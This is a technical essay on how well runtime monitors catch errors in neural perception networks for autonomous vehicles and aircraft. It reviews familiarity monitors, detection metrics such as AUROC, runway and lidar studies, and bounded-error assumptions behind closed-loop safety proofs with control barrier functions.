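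Many activation patterns can produce the same logit. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, look for differences between these patterns in neurons with weights near zero. Such neurons hardly affect the logit for the predicted class, even when their activations are unusual. In one ImageNet class, the average logit was 8.96 for images that belonged there and 8.14 for images of unknown things that the network had assigned to it, so a threshold on the logit would separate them poorly. Rabinowitz and colleagues combined the logit with a comparison to the class's average activations, both before and after multiplication by the weights. The average scores were then 0.65 for images that belonged and 0.37 for the unknowns, a much clearer gap.

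The neurons to monitor need to be chosen carefully, because a monitor restricted to those that most affect the class score, like the one for stop signs, can miss unusual activations that a misclassified input produces in other neurons.

Rabinowitz and colleagues also argue that their method should tend to reject misclassified images of known classes, because it compares each image with the average of the wrong class, which should lower its score. This is a fair reply to the worry about the class check, and the comparison probably works for many errors. It works least well when the input produces nearly all the features of the wrong class.

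### Looking for what is missing

A more general explanation is the familiarity hypothesis, which holds that networks detect new kinds of objects mainly by the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. During training, a network develops neurons that respond to patterns useful for the known classes. If it has never seen an electric unicycle, it may have no neuron for one, and the unicycle then produces only a weak response in the neurons for known classes such as cars and bicycles.

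In a classifier trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, images from the known classes drive an average of about ten features above a value of 1, while images from the other four classes drive only about six. Blurring the object in a picture shows which features respond to it. In pictures of new classes, weak responses from those features account for nearly all the variation in the highest logit.

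The hypothesis predicts both false alarms and missed detections. Hiding part of a known object removes familiar features and can cause a false alarm. An image containing both a familiar and a new object can pass because the familiar object supplies all the expected features, so a check on the whole image could miss a unicycle beside a parked car. Likewise, a wrong output looks unfamiliar only if familiar features are missing, and a white strip at the side of a runway may have all the features that the network uses to recognise a centre line.

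In *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) tested how similarity affects detection. They trained networks from scratch on 745 bird species and then showed the networks species absent from the training data. Any species name a network gives such a bird is wrong, so a detector should reject it. Lang and colleagues measured detection by the AUROC, the probability that a random familiar image gets a higher familiarity score than a random new one, which would be 50% if the scores were random.

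For new birds from the same genus as a known species, the highest logit achieved an AUROC of only 68.0%. In a similar experiment with insects, the AUROC was 75.3%. Detection generally improved as the new species became more distantly related. Lang and colleagues call confident mistakes about close relatives the "familiarity trap". Training the network to rely less on features shared by whole groups of species raised the AUROC for birds only to 69.9%.

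Measuring distances between activations did not solve this problem. With groups of five networks, the distance to the nearest training image scored 64.1% for the closest bird species, compared with 70.1% for the highest logit. This distance check is more like an activation monitor than the logit is, although it is not one of the box or on/off designs.

One exception also fits the hypothesis. Plants and fungi are less closely related to birds than other animals are, but they were harder for the networks to reject. Lang and colleagues suggest that plants often appeared in the background of the training photographs, which would have made them familiar.

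The hypothesis fits some detectors better than others. According to Rabinowitz and colleagues, several studies found weaker activations for unknown objects, but PostMax, the leading method before theirs, relies on unknown objects having stronger activations. They conclude that there is no consistent pattern and that the hypothesis mainly describes methods based on logits or softmax scores. A box monitor on a whole layer can respond to values that are too high or too low, so it has some chance of detecting an unexpected feature if a neuron responds to that feature.

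### Objects that yield no detection

A monitor that checks each detection separately cannot flag an object that the detector missed. An object detector scores many candidate rectangles and discards those with low scores. It then discards rectangles that overlap a higher-scoring one, a step called non-max suppression, so that it does not report the same object several times. The monitor checks only the rectangles that remain.

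A detector can miss a pedestrian because every rectangle around them scores too low, or because it discards their rectangle for overlapping that of a person standing in front. In both cases, the final list has no rectangle for the pedestrian, so the monitor has no predicted class or activation pattern to check, and finer accepted sets do not help. A monitor that raises an alarm when at least one detection looks unfamiliar can never raise one for an empty list.

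Error statistics can also leave out missed objects. If researchers calculate error recall over the detector's outputs, a missed pedestrian counts as neither a caught error nor a silent one, because there was no output. To count it, they need a list of the objects that were really there, which they have for labelled test images but not on the road. Cheng and colleagues make the same point in their tutorial, where they list "object not detected" as one of four ways a detector's output can be wrong.

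They also stress how long it takes to notice an error. If a car fails to perceive an object for several images in a row, it may brake too late even if a monitor eventually raises an alarm. At ten images per second, a car driving at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 metres between images.

A monitor for the whole image always has an activation pattern to check, but the pattern may look normal. If the detector missed a pedestrian because the neurons for pedestrians responded weakly, the pattern may resemble the one for an empty road, which is very common in training data. The pedestrian may still leave other traces in the activations, and researchers have trained monitors on examples of missed objects to find these traces.

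### How close the activations have to be

An obvious objection to the shared-activation argument is that two different images will rarely produce exactly the same activations. This is true of most layers with many real-valued neurons, but a weaker version of the argument survives. Suppose that the activations of two scenes differ by at most η and that the later layers enlarge any difference by at most a factor *L*. The two estimates *ŝ*₁ and *ŝ*₂ then differ by at most *L*η, and

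|*s*₁ − *s*₂| ≤ |*s*₁ − *ŝ*₁| + |*ŝ*₁ − *ŝ*₂| + |*ŝ*₂ − *s*₂|

If both estimates are within ε of the truth, the right-hand side is at most 2ε + *L*η. So if the true states differ by more than that, at least one estimate is off by more than ε. For example, if ε is 1.5 metres and *L*η is 0.5 metres, at least one estimate is off by more than 1.5 metres whenever the true positions are more than 3.5 metres apart.

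The monitor could now accept one scene and reject the other, but the boundary of its accepted set would have to run between two nearly identical patterns. Engineers usually widen the accepted set instead, adding tolerance around recorded patterns to reduce false alarms. The set also records only patterns from correct outputs, so it has no examples of errors to show where such a boundary should go. I expect few monitors of this kind to separate the scenes at a tolerable false alarm rate.

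Monitoring an earlier layer is a more promising response. Later layers can lose information but cannot recover it, so two images that look the same near the output may still differ in an earlier layer. Valentin considers reversible networks, which lose no information, but judges them too restrictive and computationally demanding for the runway task.

Earlier layers also retain differences that do not matter, such as shadows and the colour of the sky, so retaining more information may not help, as Yang and colleagues' results illustrate. They took a network pretrained on varied images, left it unchanged and measured distances between its features. This check detected different kinds of picture well but distinguished similar ones poorly. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary inputs, it accepted only 0.9% of images from other domains but 79.7% of images that came from the right domain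 and belonged to an unknown class.

Guérin and colleagues argue that a misclassified image probably does look different, with activations unlike those of other images in its class. Their ResNet-34 network misclassified 127 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They plotted the activations for four classes, using UMAP to reduce them to two dimensions. The correctly classified images formed compact clusters, and the misclassified ones often lay well away from them.

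They caution against relying on intuition from such plots, because the two-dimensional points are not the real data. They therefore ran a box monitor on 54 combinations of networks and test data, building it once with the misclassified training images and once without. Leaving those images out raised average error recall from 0.75 to 0.77, while precision, the share of rejected outputs that were wrong, stayed at 0.68. The improvement was consistent enough to be statistically clear, but small. The test data also included foreign, distorted and deliberately manipulated images, so these averages do not measure errors on ordinary inputs alone.

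The monitor compares an image with the class that the network predicted, and an image far from its true class may be close to that class. For example, an 80 sign can be far from the other 80 signs because it is among the 30 signs. The plots include only training images, and the errors among them may also be unusual, since the network got these images wrong even after training on their correct labels. It misclassified about 0.25% of the training images but 6.3% of the undistorted test images.

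## How many errors the monitors let through

Cheng and colleagues tested their 2018 on/off monitor on inputs that resemble the training data. They didn't report the share of errors it caught, but for the handwritten digits this follows from their alarm percentages. The network misread 119 of 10,000 digits. The table shows how many of these errors the monitor caught at each γ, the number of bits by which a pattern may differ from a recorded one without raising an alarm.

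| γ | Caught errors | Silent errors | Error recall | False alarm rate | Accepted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no monitor | 0 | 119 | 0% | 0% | 1.19% |
| 0 | 82 | 37 | 69% | 6.9% | 0.40% |
| 1 | 44 | 75 | 37% | 1.6% | 0.77% |
| 2 | 19 | 100 | 16% | 0.4% | 1.01% |

At γ = 0 the monitor rejects about two thirds of the errors, but also about 7% of the correctly read digits. At γ = 2 false alarms are rare, but 100 of the 119 errors get through. The error rate among accepted digits is then 1.01%, compared with 1.19% without the monitor.

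Cheng and colleagues read the same figures more favourably. At γ = 2 the monitor raises an alarm on 0.6% of images, and the network is wrong on 31.66% of those, about 27 times its average error rate, so an alarm is quite informative. They also suggest that developers could watch for a rise in alarms as a sign that road conditions have drifted away from the training data. Neither use requires high error recall, but a controller that relies on every accepted output does, so the monitor at γ = 2 gives it very little protection.

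The stop-sign percentages fit a set of 240 images. If that was the size of the set, the monitor raised 79, 36, 17 and 11 alarms as γ went from 0 to 3, and 8, 7, 7 and 6 of them fell on errors. False alarms dropped from 71 to 5 while the monitor caught only two fewer errors, a much better trade-off than on the digits. But these counts are very small and reconstructed from rounded percentages. Error recall can't be calculated from them, because the published error rate of 3.27% is for the whole network on all 43 kinds of sign. Recall at γ = 3 was at most 75%, because the monitor missed at least two errors that it had caught at γ = 0.

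### Test sets that mix in unfamiliar images

Results like these are scarce for ordinary inputs. Henzinger and colleagues tested how well their box monitor detects novel classes, and they describe finding errors that do not come from novelty as a separate task, called failure prediction. A table in the survey by Schotschneider and colleagues lists 16 monitoring methods and the kind of event each one captures. Only three entries mention misclassifications in general, in-distribution errors or missed objects. Most of the others concern out-of-distribution inputs or deliberate attacks.

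Guérin and colleagues counted wrong outputs on test sets that combined ordinary and unfamiliar images. The ordinary images came from three collections of small pictures: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, which contains house numbers. They paired the test images from each collection with nine unfamiliar sets. Three contained classes the network had never learned, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial attacks. They ran each of the 27 resulting test sets with two network designs.

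The researchers' first experiment simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector. Nobody has such a detector, but they knew which test images were unfamiliar and could reject exactly those. On the new-class sets, the median error recall was below 0.93, so even a perfect detector of new classes missed more than 7% of the errors in the median case.

A recall of 0.93 still sounds high, and an example shows where it comes from. One network in the study misclassifies 6.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Suppose the test set contains 10,000 ordinary images and 10,000 from new classes.

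- The network makes 630 errors on the ordinary images.
- It makes 10,000 errors on the new-class images, because it has no correct label to give them.
- The perfect detector rejects all the new-class images and accepts all the ordinary ones, so its error recall is 10,000 ÷ 10,630, or 94%.

The perfect detector's error recall on the ordinary images alone is zero. In this example, a monitor's handling of the 630 ordinary errors can change its total recall by at most six percentage points. The 94% also depends mostly on the network's error rate. If the network got 27% of the ordinary images wrong, the same detector would score 79%.

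When Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 images by a factor of 3, the network still classified 55.2% of them correctly. On 10,000 original and 10,000 brightened images, a perfect detector, which rejects every brightened image and accepts every original, would catch 4,480 of 5,110 errors, a recall of 88%, and raise 5,520 false alarms. Across their experiments, the perfect detector caught a smaller share of errors on changed and attacked images than on new classes.

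The box monitor's average error recall of 0.77 and precision of 0.68 come from these same mixed test sets, so they have the same problem. The mixture raises precision too. In the new-class example above, 53% of all outputs are wrong, so rejecting images at random would give a precision of 0.53, compared with 0.06 on the ordinary images alone. The box monitor's 0.68 is therefore not comparable with the on/off monitor's 0.32 on ordinary digits, and may well be less impressive.

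The researchers compared six monitors, two based on features and four on the network's output scores. The box monitor clearly had the highest error recall, but it did not stand out at recognising unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) images. A developer who chose a monitor by its out-of-distribution results could therefore easily choose the wrong one for catching errors.

### AUROC, and what it leaves open

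A box monitor either accepts an output or flags it, but most monitors give each output an alarm score, and the engineer sets the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more errors and raises more false alarms. The AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds. For error detection, it is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen right one.

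Suppose a monitor gives three wrong outputs alarm scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two right ones 0.5 and 0.2. The wrong output scores higher in five of the six pairs of a wrong and a right output, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. To catch all three errors, the threshold has to be low enough to include 0.3, which also flags the right output at 0.5. The false alarm rate at full recall is therefore 50%, even with an AUROC of 0.83.

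Researchers who study out-of-distribution detection calculate the AUROC in the same way, but with unfamiliar inputs in place of wrong outputs. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. The features of cats and dogs overlapped heavily because the training task did not require the network to tell them apart.

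Li and colleagues also estimated how well any check on the features could do. For several ImageNet networks, they trained a linear classifier on features from both ordinary and unfamiliar images. Builders of a real monitor couldn't do this because they don't have the unfamiliar images. The classifier still made mistakes on held-out images. With the largest network in the study, its AUROC on a difficult set of new classes was more than 5 points short of perfect. Li and colleagues call this shortfall irreducible, which is a little too strong because a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one missed. Still, the best real method did worse than the linear classifier.

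Much of the remaining gap came from features irrelevant to the comparison. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the directions that best distinguished a given unfamiliar set raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But those directions worsened detection of other sets, so an engineer would need to know in advance what kind of unfamiliar input to expect.

These results all concern unfamiliar inputs, not ordinary errors. They are relevant here because people hope a familiarity monitor will catch both, and unfamiliar inputs are easier to catch.

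Choosing a good threshold also depends on knowing the threat in advance. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested 24 monitors against nine kinds of unfamiliar or manipulated images. They compared thresholds chosen using ordinary images alone with thresholds chosen after adding examples of the tested threat, other threats, or both. Thresholds worked best when they were chosen using examples of the tested threat. Adding examples of other threats did not provide the same benefit and often made the results worse.

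One of their examples shows how much can change while the AUROC stays at 0.848 in every row. It applies the Mahalanobis distance to a CIFAR-10 network under an attack that alters each image only slightly. The researchers chose each threshold to maximise either F1, which combines precision and recall, or the g-mean, which is √(error recall × (1 − false alarm rate)).

| Images used to choose the threshold | Quantity maximised | Error recall | False alarm rate |
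|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary only | F1 | 97.1% | 45.1% |
| ordinary only | g-mean | 90.9% | 31.9% |
| ordinary and the same attack | F1 | 90.9% | 31.9% |
| ordinary and the same attack | g-mean | 87.9% | 28.7% |
| ordinary and other threats | F1 | 93.7% | 35.1% |
| ordinary and other threats | g-mean | 61.3% | 15.7% |

Dang and colleagues picked this example because the thresholds differed so much, so the spread is not typical. The test sets again mix ordinary and unfamiliar images. Still, a monitor with a good AUROC missed between 3% and 39% of the errors, depending on how the threshold was set, which an engineer has to decide before seeing the threat. In an early version of the experiments, maximising F1 without correcting for the unequal numbers of right and wrong outputs set a threshold that rejected every test image in 116 of 864 cases.

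### Distance and confidence on ordinary images

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest comparison for ordinary images alone. It compares methods from four research communities that had mostly tested their work separately, and ranks them by the area under the risk-coverage curve. To calculate this area, one sorts the outputs from most to least trusted, accepts them one by one, and averages the error rates among the accepted outputs after each step.

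For example, suppose one of four outputs is wrong. If the method ranks the wrong output last, the error rates among the first one, two, three and four outputs accepted are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, which average 6%. If it ranks the wrong output third, the rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 15%. A more accurate network also lowers the average, which is deliberate because fewer errors leave less to detect.

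The table gives this average for the study's six ordinary test sets. The first two columns of results compare the softmax score with the Mahalanobis distance, both on a vision transformer, a large network pretrained on ImageNet. The last two compare the softmax score with ConfidNet on smaller convolutional networks. ConfidNet is an additional network trained to predict how much probability the classifier gives to the true class, so it is an error predictor, not a familiarity monitor.

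| Ordinary test images | Transformer, softmax score | Transformer, feature distance | Smaller network, softmax score | Smaller network, ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild animals (iWildCam) | 8.61% | 18.8% | 6.23% | 14.3% |
| ImageNet categories (BREEDS) | 0.19% | 0.47% | 0.82% | 0.83% |
| Tissue samples (CAMELYON) | 0.01% | 0.12% | 1.01% | 0.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.42% | 2.14% | 7.02% | 7.27% |
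| CIFAR-10 | 0.10% | 0.15% | 0.56% | 0.53% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.40% | 0.52% | 0.49% | 0.48% |

The feature distance did worse than the softmax score on all six sets, but it often did better on images from new classes. For example, when a network was trained on some of the ten digits in SVHN and tested with the others mixed in, the average was 12.4% with the distance and 14.7% with the score. We would expect this from a method that looks for unfamiliar inputs, and it suggests that the method's success with those inputs does not carry over to ordinary errors.

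ConfidNet halved the average on tissue samples, more than doubled it on wild animals, and made little difference elsewhere. Jaeger and colleagues also tried to improve the softmax score by running the network 50 times with random neurons switched off and averaging the scores. This method beat ConfidNet on every ordinary set except the tissue samples.

A rounding problem may have made the softmax score look worse in earlier research. Computers usually store these scores with 32 bits, which rounds a score extremely close to 1 to exactly 1. On CIFAR-10, this affected 82% of the transformer's outputs, and rounded outputs can no longer be ranked against one another. With 64 bits, the AUROC for separating wrong outputs from right ones rose from 0.859 to 0.949.

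Schotschneider and colleagues rate monitors of internal values above monitors of outputs for ordinary errors, giving them two ticks against one. The transformer results suggest the opposite. That comparison did not include box or on/off monitors, so it doesn't show how well they would do. But they keep less information about the activations than a Mahalanobis distance does, so they probably wouldn't do much better. The softmax score still misses confident errors.

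### Detecting a runway during landing

A vehicle's perception network often has to locate objects as well as name them. In an April 2026 study, Dario and colleagues trained a small object detector to find the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that it had not seen in training. They counted an image as wrong if the detector missed the runway or drew a rectangle whose overlap with the true one was less than 70% of the area the two covered together.

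Three monitors checked the system:

- The operating-domain monitor uses the aircraft's position and attitude to check that it is inside the cone of approaches the system was designed for.
- The image-property monitor measures brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges, and rejects an image if any of the four is extreme compared with the training images.
- The box monitor checks the values in the detector's last layer against boxes built from correct detections.

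Of the three monitors, only the box monitor uses the network's internal activations. The study reports caught errors (safety gain), silent errors (residual hazard) and false alarms (availability cost) as shares of all images.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the detector's own error rate, about 0.202. Error recall is the safety gain divided by that sum, and the accepted error rate is the residual hazard divided by the share of images accepted. The last two columns of the table list both measures, calculated from the published figures.

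| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error recall | Accepted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 20.2% |
| operating domain | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 19.6% |
| image properties | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19.9% |
| **box** | **0.040** | **0.162** | **0.066** | **20%** | **18.1%** |
| operating domain + image properties | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 37% | 19.5% |
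| operating domain + box | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 37% | 17.6% |
| image properties + box | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 35% | 18.0% |
| all three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 17.7% |

The box monitor caught about 88 of the roughly 447 images that the detector got wrong and let the other four fifths through. It also rejected about 146 images that the detector got right. This was a test of a familiarity monitor on mostly ordinary inputs, although some images came from outside the intended approach cone.

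Using all three monitors together cuts the residual hazard by almost half, from 0.202 to 0.105, but they reject 41% of all images to do so. The detector is still wrong on 17.7% of the images they accept. Rejecting images at random would also reduce the residual hazard, but it would leave the error rate among accepted images at 20.2%. The operating-domain and image-property monitors are barely better than chance at picking out errors. The box monitor is about twice as good as chance, since it rejects 10.6% of the images and catches 20% of the errors.

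Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement one another, and the figures support this. Together the three caught 48% of the errors, close to the figure of about 51% expected if they caught errors independently, so each one finds errors that the others miss. The researchers also conclude that the monitors currently reject too many good outputs for use in safety-critical systems.

Part of the box monitor's low recall probably comes from images where the detector found nothing. The study reports a precision of 0.869 and a recall of 0.781 for the detector itself, and these imply that at least 220 or so of the 2,212 images contained no rectangle at all. A check on each rectangle has nothing to examine there, so unless someone adds a rule for empty images, it accepts them. On the remaining errors, the monitor's recall would then be nearer 40%. This is only a rough estimate, because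 the published figures don't fit together exactly. (A detector recall of 0.781 would make at least 21.9% of the images wrong, not 20.2%.)

In a second experiment, the researchers damaged the test images in five ways, each at three levels of severity. The cells below give the results for small, medium and large damage as shares of all images.

| Damage | Wrong outputs | Caught by the box monitor | Caught by the image-property monitor |
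|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.281 / 0.451 / 0.605 | 0.066 / 0.128 / 0.204 | 0.238 / 0.446 / 0.605 |
| Defocus blur | 0.246 / 0.421 / 0.616 | 0.055 / 0.094 / 0.130 | 0.073 / 0.421 / 0.616 |
| Fog | 0.242 / 0.261 / 0.293 | 0.050 / 0.057 / 0.080 | 0.089 / 0.199 / 0.281 |
| Frosted blur | 0.272 / 0.386 / 0.407 | 0.049 / 0.062 / 0.083 | 0.052 / 0.060 / 0.284 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.319 / 0.600 / 0.816 | 0.039 / 0.037 / 0.047 | 0.319 / 0.600 / 0.816 |

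The box monitor's error recall ranged from 6% to 34% on these images, even though they are plainly unlike the training data. Under the heaviest noise, the detector was wrong on 82% of the images, and the monitor accepted 94% of those errors. A likely reason, again, is that the detector often found nothing in the noise and so gave the monitor nothing to check, but the study did not test this.

The image-property monitor caught every error under noise and under the heavier defocus blur, but it did so by rejecting practically every image, including the 68% that the detector still got right under the mildest noise. Rejecting so many images may be acceptable when the damage is severe, because such images should be rare in service. Frosted blur is more worrying because, at medium severity, it made 39% of the outputs wrong, and 27.5% of all images produced errors that neither monitor caught.

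### Missed objects in lidar scans

Monitors that learn from examples of errors have an obvious advantage over monitors that learn only from correct outputs. In *TRIM* (October 2026), Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati trained a monitor of the first kind to predict when a lidar detector has missed something. The detector, CenterPoint, finds vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in the cloud of points that a laser scanner records. The data come from nuScenes, a public collection of 20-second driving scenes.

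The monitor works in three steps:

1. For each channel in two of the detector's early and middle layers, it calculates five statistics over the whole scene: the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum, and the 5th and 95th percentiles.
2. It collects these statistics for the current scan and the three before it.
3. A small neural network turns them into a probability that the detector has missed at least one object in the current scan.

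The researchers trained this network on 22,507 labelled scans, 3,040 of which contained an object the detector had missed. They considered only objects up to 50 metres ahead and within 5.5 metres to either side, and counted an object as missed if the detector found nothing of the right type within 3 metres of it. The 6,019 test scans came from other scenes in the same collection, so they were ordinary inputs. The detector had missed at least one object in 918 of them, or 15.3%.

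The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.704, which means that, given one scan with a miss and one without, it gives the scan with the miss the higher alarm score about seven times in ten. The next table shows its performance at particular thresholds. The accepted error rates are calculated from the published false alarm rates and the number of scans.

| Error recall | False alarm rate | Accepted error rate |
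|---|---|---|
| no monitor | 0% | 15.3% |
| 50% | 23.9% | 10.6% |
| 80% | 50.2% | 6.8% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 4.8% |
| 95% | 75.9% | 3.6% |

At 95% recall, the monitor catches about 872 of the 918 scans with a miss and raises a false alarm on about 3,870 of the 5,101 others. The test scans are half a second apart, so the monitor raises more than one false alarm per second of driving. The accepted error rate falls to less than a quarter of its original value, a far bigger reduction than in the runway study. However, the vehicle would be on its fallback almost four fifths of the time.

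The study also tested a familiarity check on the same scans, measuring the distance from a scan's statistics to those of the 50 nearest training scans without a miss. Its AUROC was 0.617, with 87.4% false alarms at 95% recall. A monitor trained on the same statistics from a single scan had an AUROC of 0.679, with 82.6% false alarms at the same recall. Learning from examples of errors therefore helped more than adding the three earlier scans, but neither brought the false alarm rate close to a usable level.

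The detector's confidence score did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.436. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that scans with a missed object tend to show busier scenes, where at least one of the many objects gets a very high score. The softmax score works well in image classification, but evidently not for objects that the detector never reported.

Early layers carried more of the signal than late ones. A monitor that used only the middle layer had an AUROC of 0.694, while one that used only the layer closest to the output had 0.637. Adding that last layer to the other two lowered the AUROC from 0.704 to 0.692. This fits the idea that when a detector misses an object, its later layers discard traces of that object.

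Yatbaz and colleagues present their monitor as a lightweight supporting signal, not a standalone safety mechanism. At 99% error recall, every version they tested raised a false alarm on more than 90% of the scans where the detector had missed nothing.

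## How an accepted error breaks a closed-loop proof

When a monitor accepts a wrong estimate, a closed-loop proof covers what happens next only if the error stays within the proof's assumed bound. Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares this kind of guarantee to driving with an imprecise speedometer. A driver who knows the needle is never off by more than 5 miles per hour can avoid speeding by keeping it 5 below the limit. If the needle is off by 20, the same habit may not prevent speeding, and the driver can't tell by looking at the needle.

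### The bounded-error assumption

Let *x* be the true state and *x̂* = *x* + *e* the network's estimate. The bounded-error assumption is that |*e*| ≤ ε for every state and every image the vehicle might meet under the conditions the proof covers. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical approach, which first bounds the perception error and then verifies the vehicle under that bound. The proof treats the camera and network as one sensor that may return any value within ε of *x*.

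A small example shows how such a proof works. A vehicle drives along a road, and *x* is its distance to the right of the centre line in metres, so negative values are to the left. In every frame the controller moves the vehicle back by a fifth of its estimated offset, while wind and bumps push it sideways by *w*:

*x*_next = *x* − 0.2(*x* + *e*) + *w* = 0.8*x* − 0.2*e* + *w*

Suppose the perception error is at most 0.5 m in either direction, the disturbance *w* is at most 0.1 m, and the vehicle must stay within 2 m of the centre.

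1. In the worst case, error and disturbance push the same way, so |*x*_next| ≤ 0.8|*x*| + 0.2 · 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.8|*x*| + 0.2.
2. If |*x*| ≤ 1, the right-hand side is at most 1.
3. A vehicle that starts within 1 m of the centre is therefore still within 1 m after one step, and by repetition after any number of steps.

The region within one metre of the centre is an invariant set, meaning the vehicle never leaves it once inside. The region ends one metre short of the safe limit.

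For any other bound ε, the same calculation gives a smallest invariant set that extends ε + 0.5 m on either side. This controller can therefore tolerate any ε up to 1.5 m. With a larger ε, no invariant set fits inside the 2 m limit and the proof fails.

### Measurement-robust control barrier functions

Real vehicles have more complicated dynamics, and engineers often keep them safe with a control barrier function. This is a function *h* of the state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. For the 2 m limit on the right, one could use *h*(*x*) = 2 − *x*.

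Suppose the vehicle moves according to *ẋ* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, where *f* describes its motion without any command and *g* the effect of the command *u*. The command is safe if

*L_f h*(*x*) + *L_g h*(*x*) *u* ≥ −α(*h*(*x*))

The left-hand side is the rate at which *h* changes. Its first term comes from the vehicle's own motion and its second from the command. α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, so *h* can fall quickly when the vehicle is far from the edge, only more slowly as it gets closer, and not at all on the edge. A safety filter changes the ordinary controller's command as little as possible to satisfy this inequality.

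The filter needs the true state, but it only has an estimate. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, therefore evaluate everything at *x̂* and subtract a margin:

*L_f h*(*x̂*) + *L_g h*(*x̂*) *u* − ε(*y*)(*K*₁ + *K*₂ + *K*₃‖*u*‖) ≥ −α(*h*(*x̂*))

Here *y* is the measurement, such as a camera image, and ε(*y*) is the largest error the network can make on it. *K*₁, *K*₂ and *K*₃ limit how much *L_f h*, α(*h*) and *L_g h* can change per unit change in the state. The margin grows with the size of the command because a mistake about what a command will do matters more when the command is large.

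The proof that this filter keeps the vehicle safe takes four steps:

1. Write *c*(*x*, *u*) = *L_f h*(*x*) + *L_g h*(*x*)*u* + α(*h*(*x*)). The vehicle stays safe if *c* is never negative at the true state.
2. Replacing *x̂* by *x* changes *c* by at most (*K*₁ + *K*₂ + *K*₃‖*u*‖) · ‖*x̂* − *x*‖.
3. By assumption ‖*x̂* − *x*‖ ≤ ε(*y*), so the change is at most (*K*₁ + *K*₂ + *K*₃‖*u*‖) · ε(*y*).
4. The filter chose *u* so that *c*(*x̂*, *u*) is at least this large. Hence *c*(*x*, *u*) ≥ 0.

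Only step 3 concerns the network's accuracy, and it is an assumption.

For a vehicle whose command sets its sideways speed directly (*ẋ* = *u*), with *h*(*x*) = 2 − *x* and α(*h*) = *h*, the filter's inequality reduces to *u* ≤ 2 − *x̂* − ε. With ε = 0.5 and a correct estimate of 1 m, the filter allows at most 0.5 m/s towards the limit. If the vehicle is exactly on the limit but the network's estimate puts it on the centre line, an error of −2 m, the filter allows up to 1.5 m/s to the right, and a command it allows can take the vehicle out of the safe set.

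So where does ε(*y*) come from? Dean and colleagues model the error in terms of the training data:

‖*e*(*x*)‖ ≤ *L*γ + σ / √*N*(*x*)

*N*(*x*) is the number of training examples whose state lies within a distance γ of *x*, *L* measures the smoothness of the relation between images and states, and σ reflects noise in the training labels. The bound shrinks where training images are plentiful. The researchers also calculate how much error the filter can tolerate at each state and suggest collecting more images where that tolerance is low.

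They support the formula with a result for a simple method that averages the labels of similar training images. That result holds only with high probability and for one image at a time, and they note that extending it to a whole region is not trivial. For a neural network, the formula is a modelling choice. They also assume that the true state can always be recovered from the image, which excludes environments where two places look the same.

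The robust filter was tested on a simulated Segway that had to keep its pitch angle and pitch rate within limits. With a constant 0.2 subtracted from the measured pitch, an ordinary safety filter let the Segway leave the safe set, while the robust filter with ε = 0.2 kept it inside. In a second test, a regression model trained on 800 labelled images estimated position and pitch from a virtual camera. The robust filter again kept the Segway safe, even though the largest error in that run was 0.201, slightly above the 0.2 limit in the proof's premise.

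In *ATOM-CBF*, Yun and Azizan (2025) object that earlier work validated such bounds on constant offsets and classical regression, not on deep networks, whose true error on unfamiliar inputs can far exceed ε. Their bound grows with the network's measured uncertainty instead of being fixed in advance.

### Bounds that depend on nearby training data

Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, go further towards deriving the bound. They consider vehicles with linear dynamics and combine two facts. The error grows with the distance from the training data, and the distance from the training data grows with the error:

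- ‖*e*‖ ≤ *R*₀ + *S* · *d*, where *R*₀ is the largest error on the training data, *d* is the distance to the nearest training state, and *S* is the steepest rate at which the error grows with that distance.
- *d* ≤ *D* + *G* · ‖*e*‖, where *D* is how far the vehicle would stray with perfect perception and *G* is how strongly the controller turns perception errors into movement.

If *S* · *G* is less than 1, the feedback between the two dies out, and substituting the second line into the first gives

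‖*e*‖ ≤ (*R*₀ + *S* · *D*) / (1 − *S* · *G*)

(The published formula lacks the factor *S* in front of *D*, apparently by mistake.) The vehicle must also stay close enough to the training data for *S* to apply.

This could produce the 0.5 m in the road example. Suppose all the training images come from the centre line, the network errs there by at most 0.1 m, and the error grows by at most 0.4 m for every metre from the line. Disturbances alone can push the vehicle 0.5 m off, so *D* = 0.5, and a constant error of 1 m eventually shifts the vehicle by 1 m, so *G* = 1. The bound is (0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5)/(1 − 0.4 × 1) = 0.5 m.

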